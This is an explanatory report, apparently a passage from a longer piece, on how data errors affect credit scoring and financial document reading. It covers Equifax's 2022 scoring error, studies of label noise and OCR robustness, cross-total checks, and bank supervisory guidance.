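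The figures for 25 points are compatible because Equifax's *Credit Scores* counts shifts in either direction, while the CFPB counted only falls. If Equifax's total was close to 300,000, roughly as many people gained 25 points as lost them. Wrongly raised scores can also do harm, since a lender may approve a loan that the borrower can't repay. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* cites a 1 June 2022 alert from Freddie Mac, a housing finance agency, which said Equifax had told it that about 12% of the scores released in the period might be wrong. Fortune (2022) reported that the figure of "millions" in the headline came from bank executives and unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Equifax didn't confirm it. The company explained the error publicly on 2 August, nearly four months after fixing it.

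A second coding error that March duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April, but the fix didn't remove the existing duplicates. Equifax didn't finish removing those until at least November, and it found 10,000 older ones in the process.

In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty for both the coding error and years of failings in how it handled consumers' disputes. The bureau found that Equifax had put "test code" on a live server and had broken its legal duty to follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy". Equifax must review any system change likely to affect consumers' files and monitor the results. It agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

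A simple test would probably have caught the error. If the change altered 12% of scores and engineers had rescored 100 randomly chosen files with the old and new code, the chance of seeing no difference would have been about 3 in a million ($0.88^{100}$). Such a test has to include several dates, because code with a fixed date gives correct results on that date. No public source shows how many people lost a loan or paid more because of the error. To find out, lenders would have to rerun their decisions with the corrected scores.

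### Errors in the records used for training

Equifax's error affected records in use, whereas Maurino (2025) studied errors in training records in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*. He took a public dataset of about 32,600 loans, of which 21.8% ended in default, and dropped the rows with missing values. He then introduced errors into 30% or 50% of the training data, trained standard classifiers with default settings and tested them on clean data. The table gives the F1 scores.

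| Classifier | Clean training data | 30% of labels wrong | 50% of labels wrong | 30% duplicated rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.826 | 0.624 | 0.236 | 0.963 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.558 | 0.001 | 0.955 |
| Random forest | 0.660 | 0.551 | 0.212 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.585 | 0.469 | 0.294 | 0.602 |

Wrong labels lowered every score. Flipping 30% of the labels is a severe test because most borrowers repay. Of 1,000 loans, 218 end in default, and flipping marks 65 of these as repaid and 235 repaid loans as defaults. About 60% of the loans labelled as defaults were therefore repaid. Flipping half the labels leaves no information in them, and nearest neighbours then scored about the same as tossing a coin for each loan (0.30).

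The gains from duplicates are hard to believe. Linear discriminant analysis relies on each class's averages and the spread around them. Copying randomly chosen rows hardly changes either, so it can't explain a jump from 0.826 to 0.963. Missing values, outliers and noise also raised this classifier's score, to between 0.88 and 0.93. Maurino suggests that mild errors can help a model generalise, but the clean run probably differed from the others in some other way, such as the test data. If so, the size of the losses from wrong labels is also uncertain, although their direction agrees with other studies.

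Errors in real credit files also affect some groups more than others. Maurino cites work by Blattner and Nelson, who found that common US credit scores predicted default 7–9% less well for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contain less information.

### Photographed cheques, receipts and invoices

Many records start as pictures. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a photographed document into text for a second program or a language model to use. A vision-language model can do both steps at once.

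*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how corruption affects models' answers to questions about text in images. In a pilot study, six vision-language models answered 100 questions under 18 corruptions. The researchers matched the corruptions' strengths using LPIPS, the network-based measure of image difference, so each corruption should have changed the images by a similar amount.

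| Corruption | Average share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 45% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Defocus blur | 27% |
| Slight rotation | 14% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Contrast | 4% |
| Frost | 2% |

Blur did more than twice as much harm as noise. That makes sense for text, because a stroke only a pixel or two wide separates a 3 from an 8. With 100 questions, the smallest losses could be due to chance.

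The main test had 812 questions, 75 of them about receipts, and covered 18 systems and five corruptions at three strengths. Under its worst setting, the average system kept 82.6% of its clean accuracy on documents, receipts and similar images, but only 67.6% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Invoices and bank statements are largely tables, so 82.6% may be too optimistic for them. Cheng and colleagues also tested OCR followed by a language model and found that the results depended heavily on the quality of the extracted text. The language model in this setup never receives the image, so it can't check a doubtful digit against the original.

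Corruption can also cause a model to attach a correctly read number to the wrong label. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives an example in which a parser assigned payment percentages to the wrong entries on a degraded page but not on the clean version.

There is less evidence on compression. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), JPEG compression lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score by 10.2 points and blur lowered it by 17.3, while mild compression raised GPT-5.2's score from 53.5% to 61.8%. The task was to recognise typography, such as fonts, not to read amounts, so these figures don't measure how often a bank would misread a compressed cheque.

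A model can score well on average across the fields of a document and still make a mistake on most documents. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the satellite study of the same name), asked models for the payee, amount, date and bank on 750 computer-generated cheques. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.928 over all fields, but it got all four right on only 41.7% of the cheques. The best model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the researchers had trained on similar cheques, got all four right on 88.9%. The study did not compare clean and corrupted images.

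A smaller Qwen model, trained the same way, returned the date "06/05/2024" for all 400 cheques in a set with a different design. Every training cheque was dated 2024. A format check would have accepted all 400 answers because the date is valid, but counting repeated answers would have exposed the fault.

### A misread amount that looks valid

OCR developers often report the share of characters read correctly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) argues that this measure isn't enough for financial documents, where reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 matters far more than a wrong letter in a paragraph. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of how well OCR preserves financial facts, includes a case in which a model got one digit wrong and read 21,429,000 as 21,829,000, an error of 400,000.

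Suppose an invoice has three lines, for 1,250.00, 480.00 and 75.50, and a printed total of 1,805.50. A format check accepts any number with two decimal places. A cross-total check adds up the lines and compares the sum with the printed total.

| Reading | Format check | Sum of lines | Cross-total check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Passes | 1,805.50 | Passes |
| 1,250.00 read as 12,500.00 | Passes | 13,055.50 | Fails by 11,250.00 |
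| 480.00 read as 430.00 | Passes | 1,755.50 | Fails by 50.00 |
| 1,250.00 read as 1,350.00 and 480.00 as 380.00 | Passes | 1,805.50 | Passes |
| Wrong supplier name | Passes | 1,805.50 | Passes |

The size of the gap can help a reviewer find the error. Moving the decimal point one place to the right adds nine times the true amount, so dividing the gap of 11,250 by 9 gives 1,250, the amount on the first line. On a bank statement, the opening balance plus credits minus debits should equal the closing balance. If a payment of 200 moves from the debit column to the credit column, the calculated closing balance is off by 400.

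Ordinary software should add up the line items, because a language model asked for both the lines and the total may produce figures that agree with each other but not with the page. Cheques give the amount in words as well as digits, so the system can compare the two. Identity documents have no totals, but passports contain check digits that reveal many misreadings. For names and addresses, the system needs an outside record to compare with, or the option of reporting that the text is unreadable. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced 400 test questions on degraded identity cards, receipts and invoices to measure how often models invent text they can't read.

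### What supervisors expect

In 2013 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from around the world, published principles on risk data, mainly for the largest international banks. Under these principles, a bank should be able to produce accurate, complete and up-to-date figures on its risks, even in a crisis, and reconcile them with its accounts. The principles apply to risk data whether or not a machine learning model uses it.

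On 17 April 2026, US agencies replaced their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats poor input data as a source of risk and recommends that banks assess data quality when testing models and monitor models in use. The same principles apply to data and models that a bank buys. The guidance also recommends considering what happens when several models rely on the same data, which is how one error at Equifax could affect many decisions.

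The guidance has large gaps, however. It is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative AI, which probably includes vision-language models that read cheques. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software, so code like Equifax's date calculation would count only as a source of inputs. The agencies expect banks to choose their own controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

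The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, including resilience to errors and faults. A lender that trained its model on mislabelled loan defaults would have a problem under Article 10, while wrong input values once the model is in use fit better under Article 15.

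An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Regulators cannot enforce them before then, so it is still unknown how many errors they will tolerate in a lender's data.
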